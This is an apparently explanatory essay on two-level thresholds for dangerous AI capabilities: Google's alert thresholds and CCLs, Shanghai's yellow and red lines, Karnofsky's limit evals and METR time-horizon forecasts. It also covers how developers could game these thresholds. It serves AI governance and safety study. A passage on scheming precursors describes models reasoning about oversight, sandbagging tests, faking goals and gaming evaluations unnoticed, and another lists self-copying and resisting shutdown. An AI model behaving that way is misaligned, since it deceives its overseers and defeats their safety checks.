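# Early-Warning Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities and How They Can Be Gamed

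## What a two-level threshold for dangerous AI capabilities is

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. Some of the rules for these tests set two levels for each ability. Reaching the lower level serves as a warning, and reaching the upper one requires strict safeguards or a halt. Google used this scheme for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in mid-2025. In a set of hacking exercises, the model solved 6 of the 12 hard problems, which Google places at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional. The model's cyber results passed Google's warning level, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level, at which a model can cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google responded by testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up its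 work on safeguards, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

Google thought at the time that revisions over the next few months might reach the critical level. About eight months later, a successor was still between the warning and critical levels, although it had stronger cyber skills than the model before it, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The models may have moved towards the critical level more slowly than Google had feared, or it may be harder to declare that a model has reached a critical level written in words than that it has reached a score on a test.

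### The terms

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests mostly use stand-ins for the harmful task, because nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the usual kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that a person grades, practical tasks that the model attempts using software tools, and trials in which people try something difficult with the model's help.

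Failure on a stand-in test is more informative than success. A model that cannot answer questions about a pathogen is unlikely to be much help in making one, but answering them correctly doesn't show that a model could help, because the job takes more than that knowledge. Failure is also evidence only about the abilities the test covers. Google treats poor scores on its older hacking exercises as ruling out fully automated attacks, but not useful help to a human attacker, who might get that help in a phase of the attack that the exercises leave out.

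A two-level threshold has a lower trigger, which calls for closer testing, reporting or preparation when crossed, and an upper limit, at which the rules require strict safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind calls its lower trigger an alert threshold and its upper limit a Critical Capability Level (CCL). For Gemini, the company compares test results with the alert threshold, but the CCL describes what the model would let an attacker do in the world, so deciding from test results whether a model has reached the CCL takes judgement.

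The safety buffer is the gap in capability between the two levels. The lead time starts when a breach of the lower trigger is recorded and ends when the model reaches the upper limit. A breach that nobody notices therefore gives no lead time, however wide the buffer is.

Whether anyone notices a dangerous capability depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to get the most out of a model through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Shah and colleagues cite work in which tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques, raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. The number of attempts also matters. In the newer hacking exercises, Google counted a problem as solved if Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once in 30 to 50 tries. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent try has about a 40% chance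 of solving the problem at least once in 10 tries and about a 92% chance in 50. Shah and colleagues propose that testers roughly match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but they regard the right amount as an open question because there is always some further way to improve the score.

Gaming means choosing tests, effort, timing, definitions or thresholds so that a breach goes unrecorded even though the model has the capability. The Gemini results suggest how much room there is for this. The model solved half of the hard problems in the newer exercises but only 1 of 13 in the older ones. Google had a sound reason to use the newer set for this threshold, because the older one had gaps, and it did record the breach. A developer that wanted to avoid recording one could have reported only the older set. Outsiders can hardly tell whether weak elicitation is accidental or deliberate.

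### Why a single threshold is risky

Suppose a developer has only an upper limit, tests its models every three months and needs four months to build the safeguards. If a model in training passed the limit the day after a test, the developer would find out three months later and need another four to build the safeguards. Unless it stopped work, it would be developing a model above the limit without those safeguards for seven months. A lower trigger solves this only if models take at least seven months to get from the trigger to the limit.

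Google's published design condition covers the first part of that sum. The company sets its alert thresholds so that, if a model stays below one, models are unlikely to reach the corresponding CCL before the next regular round of tests. The warning should therefore come before the limit, but this alone doesn't ensure that the safeguards will be ready. Shah and colleagues state the more demanding aim of giving the developer enough time to prepare its safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. They note that developers express this buffer either in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also credits better algorithms.

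With two levels, a developer can respond to the first sign of danger with more tests and some preparation, and leave strong safeguards until later. A single low threshold would trigger those safeguards for models that can't yet do the harm. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) acknowledges that strong safeguards may slow innovation and keep useful capabilities from the public. The drawback of two levels is that somebody has to estimate how long it will be before the strong safeguards are needed.

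Any such estimate assumes that capability rises without large jumps. Shah and colleagues call this approximate continuity and define it relative to the inputs of computing power, research effort and data. Their evidence is fairly good for broad measures of ability. They cite forecasts of aggregate benchmark scores that were off by up to 20 percentage points when training computation grew tenfold. On single tasks, most reported sudden gains stay below 50 points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and the two they describe involved at least roughly a tenfold increase in computation.

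That is reassuring about the largest surprises, but a moderate error of 20 points could still use up much of a buffer. The assumption also doesn't cover how long a buffer will last. If AI systems speed up AI research, the inputs grow faster, and a buffer that once lasted six months might last two. Capability can also rise after testing ends. Someone outside the company may discover a new way of prompting or equipping a model already on sale, giving its users abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

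### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

The two levels described so far are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these from risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Compute is easy to measure, even before training, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger, so the paper recommends using it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it for AI are still highly unreliable. Capability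 is easier to assess than risk and a better guide to danger than compute. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

A two-level threshold can also be set in units of risk. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, with a duty in between to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests that AI companies use the same hundredfold gap between their lower and upper thresholds, measuring risk before any safeguards. In theory, this gives the buffer a principled width, but it requires risk estimates that Koessler and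 colleagues consider too unreliable to decide anything on their own.

### Where the idea came from

According to Anthropic, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center first suggested "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first major AI company to adopt one, and published it on 19 September 2023. The policy borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level had an if-then form. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place. The company would test for those capabilities at regular intervals as training computation grew. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's commitment at the time to pause scaling or delay release whenever capabilities got ahead of the safety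 procedures as perhaps its most notable feature.

The biosafety analogy was incomplete because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic left the definitions of those levels for later and described the arrangement as "building the airplane while flying it". That is a reasonable way to start, but a buffer requires both thresholds to be defined, because a developer cannot say how far a model is from a limit it has not yet written down. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which it now uses to assess models against a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it.

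Google DeepMind gave the warning its own tests, which Dragan and colleagues called "early warning evaluations" when the company launched its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The tests would show when a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level, and the company would run them often enough to have notice before the model got there. If a model passed one, that would trigger a plan for safeguards. At a summit in Seoul the same year, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk or in other ways, and the basic commitment did not require a second, lower level.

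Scientists from China and the West called for a two-level threshold for dangerous AI capabilities at a meeting in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. The meeting was the third session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings the two groups together. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. They were working out how to enforce IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), produced at an earlier session in Beijing in March. As Gardels summarises them in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the red lines rule out AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction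 or conduct cyberattacks.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its Venice meeting, calls for "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability which indicate that a model may cross a red line or come close to doing so. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model passed them, the developer would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that is strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it. When a model breached Google's alert threshold in 2025, the company tested more and prepared faster. The Venice proposal goes well beyond this, because a breach could leave independent experts to decide whether the developer may proceed.

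Later papers have developed different parts of the scheme. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes basing the warning on precursor capabilities, simpler skills without which a model cannot have the dangerous one, and calls them "penultimate redlines". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the idea to a government-run project, which would have to report a capability well before it reached the level that triggers a pause. The industry has adopted at least the general approach. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the task of specifying when a model's cyber skills call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

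### The two claims

Supporters of a lower trigger claim that it improves oversight. It can do so only if it is reached well before the upper limit and whoever learns of the breach can act in the time between. A warning that stays inside the company and leads only to more of the company's own tests may still be worth having, but it provides weaker oversight than the Venice participants proposed.

The opposing claim is that developers can game a lower trigger, and one way is to exploit loose wording. Pistillo points out that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's framework means by "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. A developer could then choose whichever reasonable reading suits it. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists how to reduce "gameability" among the questions left open when the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together at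 the 2025 Paris summit.

Koessler and colleagues explain why the problem is hard to eliminate by design. Once companies know the result, they have strong incentives to argue that a risk is acceptable. Fixing a threshold in advance blocks that argument but strengthens the incentive to produce a low estimate. They are writing about risk thresholds, but the reasoning seems to apply to capability tests too, where the developer usually picks the tasks and the effort. The strength of the incentive should then depend on the consequences of a breach. For Google in 2025, these were extra testing and an accelerated safeguards programme. Under the Venice proposal, a breach could stop training until outside experts agree, which would give a regulator much more leverage but also strengthen the developer's incentive not to find the breach.

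## How published designs set the two levels

Published rules vary greatly in the consequences a developer faces for a breach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies and lists capability thresholds among the features they share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such policies differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they require tests and how much buffer they leave between a test result and a threshold.

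Published designs also differ in what the lower trigger marks. Some developers use it to mark an earlier point on the way to the danger at the upper limit, and others use it to mark a smaller danger that needs its own safeguards. Researchers have also proposed using a simpler skill that a model must acquire first, or an easy test that lets the developer skip a hard one. Only some of these triggers give any indication of how close the upper limit is.

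### A lower mark on the way to the same danger

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, traces the main foreseeable routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each CCL as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. A model reaches the cyber CCL, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition no longer includes the tenfold cut in the cost of an attack that Google used as the threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

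Google sets its alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the CCL. It can base the threshold on test results, expert assessments or other information. Google runs its early warning evaluations before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, giving the model the kind of tools and extra computing time that other people would probably add. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google judges how far it is from the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards that protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or make the model harder to misuse, for instance by monitoring users. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. Reaching the alert threshold doesn't in itself stop training or release.

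Google publishes no figure for the buffer, in points or in months. It wants the alert to come before a model can reach the CCL unassessed. Suppose, for example, that a CCL corresponded to 80 on some test, and models gained at most 15 points between full assessments. An alert threshold of 65 would be low enough, because a model scoring 64 could reach only 79 by the next assessment. But if one generation of models gained 20 points, a model could go from 64 to 84 and pass both levels between assessments. Google can respond to faster progress by testing more often or by adjusting the alert threshold.

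Assessments are unevenly spaced, which makes it harder to decide how large the buffer should be. After the first release, Google does another full assessment only if a new version has gained enough capability to undermine the case that its risk is acceptable. The buffer therefore has to cover any capability gains that Google considers too small to justify a retest, as well as the jump to the next model.

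One of Google's two CCLs for AI research can be recognised only after the fact, because a model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Only the alert threshold can therefore give advance warning. Google may use the pace of its own research, as well as tests, to judge how near this CCL is. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, whereas attackers may well put more effort into misuse than Google's testers do.

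Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese nonprofit, took its red lines from the IDAIS meetings and added a yellow line as the early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) plots a model's capability against its safety. Ideally both grow at the same rate, which gives a line at 45 degrees. Beyond the red line, capability is so far ahead of safety that irreversible catastrophe becomes possible. A model reaches the yellow line first and, as in the Venice proposal, needs more than basic testing only after passing it.

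On the Shanghai graph, a safer model can be more capable before it reaches the yellow line. Google instead considers what a model could do without safeguards when comparing it with a CCL. The Shanghai graph is an illustration and has no unit of safety, so no one can plot a real model on it.

The laboratory turned the idea into a procedure in July 2025, working with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise focused on AI safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. To draw up the scenario, assessors consider where the model will be used, who or what might cause harm with it, and which capability would make the harm possible. Tests then place the model in a zone:

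- In the green zone, the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control deployment.
- In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

A yellow line has more immediate consequences than Google's alert threshold, because a developer has to control a yellow-zone model more tightly right away, while Google's response is mainly to prepare for a future danger.

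The tests measure only indirectly the outcomes that the red lines describe. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and the framework's tests for it include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions. In its 2025 assessment, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and it thought it needed more detailed threat modelling before it could make stronger claims.

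Its tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge also measure how readily a model refuses to answer. That fits a scheme that counts safety alongside capability, but it may also let a developer improve a model's standing by training it to refuse, without changing what it knows. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later added 17 difficult scenarios to the test of autonomous cyberattacks. Such updates are necessary as models master the old tasks, but they make it harder to compare models' zones across editions.

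Refusals offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can retrain the model to comply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, adapts the scheme to open-weight models. It uses the yellow and red lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, of July 2026. The usual yellow-zone safeguards are identity checks on users, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where and how people use the model. All of these require the developer to control access, which it gives up permanently when it publishes the weights.

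Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced group could get out of an open model by training it further. They also want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a model that stays on the company's servers. A developer with an open model in the yellow zone may release it only in stages or to restricted groups, such as vetted researchers. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

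Developers are supposed to use their judgement to decide how much lower the thresholds should be, weighing the deployment setting, the possible sources of threat and the model's capability against society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The same model could then be acceptable in a society with strong biosecurity but not in one without it. This makes the approach difficult to apply to a model that people in every country can download.

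Open weights also need a wider buffer, however often the developer tests, because the assessment before release has to allow for every improvement that users might make afterwards. A company that serves its own model can instead restrict access if a later test shows that the model is more dangerous than it had thought.

### A lesser harm with duties of its own

The same version of Google's framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower than CCLs and easily mistaken for alarms that a model is nearing a CCL. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) presents them as a way to catch "less extreme risks sooner". Their purpose is to catch those lesser risks, and Google can't tell from a model reaching a TCL when a model will reach the CCL.

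Google's two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons both concern help for attackers with low or medium resources. At the TCL, a model's help creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe, and at the CCL the additional expected harm is severe. Google does not define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money, so the boundary between them depends on its own assessment.

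When a model reaches the CBRN TCL, Google already has to develop safeguards against misuse, test how well they hold up and assess the remaining risk. An internal governance body must accept that risk before Google releases the model outside the company. At the CCL, Google must add a safety case, and it recommends a level of security for the weights that is meant to keep out insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

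An alert threshold instead concerns harm that a model might soon become able to cause. Google uses early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to a TCL or a CCL, but it defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. A model that has passed the CBRN TCL might be a month or several years from the CCL, so Google would still need the alert threshold to find out that the CCL was near.

In AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the TCL and the CCLs measure different abilities. A model reaches the TCL if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control. The CCLs concern speeding up AI research, or fully automating, at roughly the same cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. In principle, a model could greatly accelerate research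 while remaining poor at evading oversight, and so reach a CCL before the TCL. Google still calls the arrangement tiered because it expects misalignment risks to begin around the TCL and to become potentially severe at the CCLs.

Version 3.1 has CCLs but no TCLs for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google says it may add TCLs in other areas later. Until it does, a model that could help attackers cause significant but not severe damage triggers no duties under this framework unless it also comes close to the CCL, although Google's other safety practices still apply. The missing cyber TCL is notable because cyber is where Google recorded a breach of its alert threshold in 2025.

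OpenAI also separates its levels by the kind of harm. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2025, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. High is the lower level, but it is already the upper limit for release without these safeguards, so a developer that wants time to build them needs an earlier warning that High is near.

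Anthropic draws a similar line for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. CB-1 is already a serious level, since known agents can kill a great many people. The gap between the two levels also follows from the nature of the threats, so it guarantees no particular lead time. If designing a novel agent takes only slightly more scientific skill than explaining how to make a known one, a model could reach CB-2 very soon after CB-1.

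*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company wrote a report attesting that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold to stay under its existing safeguards. The size of this buffer depends on what the company considers far enough. Anthropic loosened its original commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

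### A precursor capability

Pistillo and Stix, of Apollo Research, respond to the Venice call for early-warning thresholds but consider capability levels too coarse for the purpose. They propose tracking precursor capabilities instead. In their example, a thief burgling a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them. They model this approach on the event trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold.

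To apply it, developers would agree on a red line, work out which skills the dangerous capability depends on, and arrange those skills in the order in which each makes the next possible. The result is a series of zones running up to the red line. Pistillo and Stix illustrate it with scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Their zones run as follows:

1. The model can reason about the oversight that might apply to it, and about how it and others can affect each other.
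2. It can reason about the exact oversight it is under, about having goals that differ from other people's, and about pursuing those goals covertly.
3. It can reason that it is less likely to succeed if others discover its goals or capabilities, and that it needs to undermine their oversight.
4. It can act covertly, deliberately do badly in tests of its capabilities, and pretend in tests to have the goals its developers want.
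5. It can act covertly and fake its goals even under strong oversight.
6. It can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

In this proposal, the buffer is the number of steps left before the red line. A developer that found a precursor skill in its tests would report it to a government AI safety institute immediately, before releasing the model. The proposal is about sharing information, so it does not assign specific safeguards to each zone. Pistillo and Stix define the red line as a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards, so a developer could continue once it has them.

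This design can give very early warning, because testers can look for the simple skills long before anyone could test for the whole capability. But some of those skills appear too early to be much use as warnings. Developers want almost any AI system to have the ability to achieve goals, which also appears in the scheming example. Many harmless models would trigger a warning based on this ability, so it would be a poor guide to how much time was left.

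The approach also assumes that the dangerous capability is impossible without each precursor. A thief with explosives doesn't need to pick the lock, and a model might reach a dangerous result by a route that the experts who drew up the zones hadn't considered. Testers who found no sign of a precursor would then be falsely reassured.

From the fourth zone on, a model can scheme by deliberately underperforming in tests, so its results may wrongly place it in an earlier zone. For a model inclined to do this, dependable warnings would have to come mostly from the first three zones, where the skills are still a matter of reasoning. Pistillo and Stix mean the example only as an illustration, and they would like a finished version to show a network of causal links between the skills.

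Companies had already used precursors less systematically. In its autonomy tests, Anthropic looked for simpler skills such as finding its way around computer systems, accumulating resources, copying itself and resisting being shut down. OpenAI had a similar list. Google broke autonomy down into acquiring resources and using them to keep additional copies of the model running. Pistillo and Stix object that these policies identify only some of the early warnings, differ between companies, and set levels that need not be causally connected. Regulators could compare developers more easily if the developers agreed on a common set of steps.

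### A cheap test in place of a costly one

The most informative tests of a dangerous capability can be slow and expensive. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) suggests that developers describe such a test before they need to run it. He calls it a "limit eval" and defines it as the hardest relevant evaluation that someone could, in principle, run and use within a year or so. In his example, a person without expertise follows the model's guidance from start to finish on a harmless task, chosen to be about as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon.

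The process begins with a tripwire, a capability serious enough to justify costly safeguards. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. The developer then describes a limit eval for the tripwire and designs cheaper tests that any model able to do well on the limit eval would also pass. Doing badly on the cheaper tests is evidence that a model would fail the limit eval too, so the developer can put off the more expensive testing. If the model does well, the developer no longer has that evidence and needs harder tests, up to the limit eval itself.

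A model might pass the limit eval, like other stand-in tests, without being dangerous. Karnofsky argues that the developer should still assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, because no practical test remains that could show otherwise. The developer would then have to put the costly safeguards in place, and delay deployment or further development if necessary.

The safety buffer in this design is the difference in difficulty between the cheap tests and the limit eval. If the cheap tests are very easy, models will pass them early, and the developer may have to pay for hard tests for years before any model is dangerous. Tests nearly as hard as the limit eval would cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to prepare. Karnofsky doesn't specify how large the difference should be or convert it into months, so a developer using this design would still need to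 forecast how fast models improve.

Limit evals would make it harder for developers to exploit vague wording in their policies, a problem Karnofsky also raises. A developer that has already published the test it would regard as decisive cannot as easily choose a convenient interpretation later. Outsiders could also check the claim that any model able to pass the limit eval would have to pass the cheaper test. They would still depend on the developer to put enough effort into running the cheaper test.

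A first check based on general ability takes even less work. After Google finishes a round of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training, it looks at features such as the model's size and scores on general benchmarks. If these show no material gain since the last full assessment, Google may not need another one. It can also run shorter versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm the model is still below the relevant levels, and it may apply the same check to models that are not at the frontier.

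METR's template for developers still behind the frontier uses this order of testing, with a general-capability threshold and a "pre-hazard" threshold. In a separate example for a hypothetical frontier developer, METR (2025) draws mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and leaves placeholders for the company to fill in. Developers who take the order of tests from a template still have to find values that suit their own models.

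Checking general ability first saves effort only if dangerous skills rise along with it. A model trained specifically on biology or hacking could be dangerous despite ordinary scores elsewhere, so the check is safest for general-purpose models trained much like earlier ones.

### How firm the upper limits are

In most of these designs, a developer can continue after reaching the upper limit if it judges its safeguards adequate. When a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google may release it outside the company once its governance body has reviewed the safety case and accepted the remaining risk. Google doesn't require the safeguards against misuse to be ready before it uses the model internally or develops it further.

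When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google may consider other companies' models. If a public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds less risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but it lets one careless developer lower the standard for others. Google may also accept weaker protection for the weights than the recommended security level if that protection matches what other companies use for similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

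The rules are somewhat stricter for the AI-research CCLs. High-risk internal uses also need approval, because an AI system that does research could cause harm inside the company. Google can still keep developing the model while it works on the deployment safeguards, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's red line comes closest to a halt. It requires the developer to suspend development, deployment or both, but only until the developer has adequately reduced the risk. The developer could choose to suspend deployment alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some company frameworks list deleting a model's weights as a possible response, while in others the strongest response is a pause.

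If the rules require a halt at the limit, a developer warned too late to have safeguards ready loses months of work, so it has a strong reason to want a wide buffer. If development can continue, the developer loses less from a late warning, but the public has less protection until the safeguards are finished. The table compares the designs on these points.

| Design | Lower trigger | Upper limit | What sets the buffer | Response at the lower trigger | Response at the upper limit |
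|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: alert thresholds | Evidence that a CCL may be near | CCL | Growth expected before the next full assessment | Response plan, usually centred on safeguards | Safety case and internal approval before outside release; development may continue |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory: yellow lines | Threat scenario that could contribute to an unacceptable outcome | Red line | Judgement about the scenario | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk is reduced |
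| Tse and colleagues: open weights | Yellow line, reached at a lower capability | Red line, reached at a lower capability | Judgement that includes society's resilience | Restricted or staged release | Suspension of release until re-evaluation |
| Google: CBRN TCL | Risk of significant but not severe harm | CCL | Difference in the scale of harm | Safeguards and internal approval before outside release | As for alert thresholds |
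| OpenAI: High and Critical | Amplifies existing routes to severe harm | Opens unprecedented routes to severe harm | Difference in the kind of harm | Safeguards before release | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2 | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons | Difference in the kind of weapon | Stronger safeguards | Further safeguards; commitment to pause loosened in 2026 |
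| Pistillo and Stix: precursor zones | Simpler skill that the dangerous capability requires | Red line | Number of causal steps left | Report to a government institute | Unacceptable without adequate safeguards |
| Karnofsky: limit evals | Good result on a cheap test | Good result on the limit eval | Difference in difficulty between the tests | Harder tests | Costly safeguards, with a delay if needed |

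## Models of how much warning the lower level gives

None of the designs in the table states its buffer in months, but a developer planning its safeguards needs to know how many months it has. That depends on how fast models improve and how quickly the developer responds. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, so the developer waits a full testing interval before it can analyse new results and start on the safeguards. A lower trigger therefore gives enough warning if

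time from trigger to limit > testing interval + analysis + time to build safeguards.

The lead time starts only when the developer records the breach, so testing and analysis use up part of the time between the trigger and the limit. The developer in the earlier example tested every three months and needed four months to build safeguards. If it also needs two months to analyse results and consult outside experts, models must take more than nine months to get from the trigger to the limit.

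### An example with task lengths

Suppose the trigger is the ability to do tasks that take a person two hours, and the limit is the ability to do eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon doesn't in itself make a model dangerous. The measure suits this example because METR has estimates going back to 2019 and the horizon has grown by fairly regular doublings. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings.

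The doubling time depends on the period measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and roughly seven months since 2019. The table below rounds the middle figure to four months. The third column subtracts the five months that testing and analysis take in the worst case. The last column gives the trigger level from which models would take nine months to reach the limit.

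| Doubling time | Time from trigger to limit | Lead time in the worst case | Trigger needed for nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 6 months | about 1 month | just under 1 hour |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 months | about 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 7 months | 14 months | 9 months | about 3 hours 15 minutes |

The safeguards take four months, so the two-hour trigger is early enough only at the slowest pace. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes that developers time their safeguards by forecasting when models will reach the threshold. In this example, fitting the trend to the wrong years could by itself make such a forecast wrong by eight months.

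METR's own record shows that the warning time is hard to measure even afterwards. METR added GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, to its chart on 6 August 2025. It added Claude Opus 4.6, which it later put at about 12 hours, on 20 February 2026. That suggests about six and a half months between the two levels. But when METR re-estimated older models on a larger set of tasks, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 94 to 121 minutes. By that estimate, o3 had already passed the two-hour trigger in April 2025, ten months before Opus 4.6. Ten months would have been enough for the developer in the example, but nobody could have recorded o3's breach until METR revised its estimate in January 2026.

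### Faster progress, and slower progress on real work

A buffer that was wide enough for past progress may be too narrow if progress speeds up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but that estimate was also very uncertain.

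If task horizons sped up by the same factor from the 89-day trend, the two doublings would take about three months instead of six, with a range of two to four and a half months. Task horizons may not have sped up by that much. METR's estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores and covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

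There is also evidence that benchmarks make the buffer look shorter than it is. Drawing partly on OpenAI's internal data, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than METR's tasks, and that the real tasks AI can handle are much shorter and are lengthening more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On this measure the agents were only around the two-hour trigger in October, eight months after METR added a model that was past the eight-hour limit on METR's tasks.

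Naam seems right about the level, but the same figures don't clearly show slow growth. In October the agents did better on the four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could manage had at least roughly doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate. Which rate matters depends on the threat. A low rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry a failed hack many times, but an attacker who gets a single chance needs reliability.

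### When one release jumps the buffer

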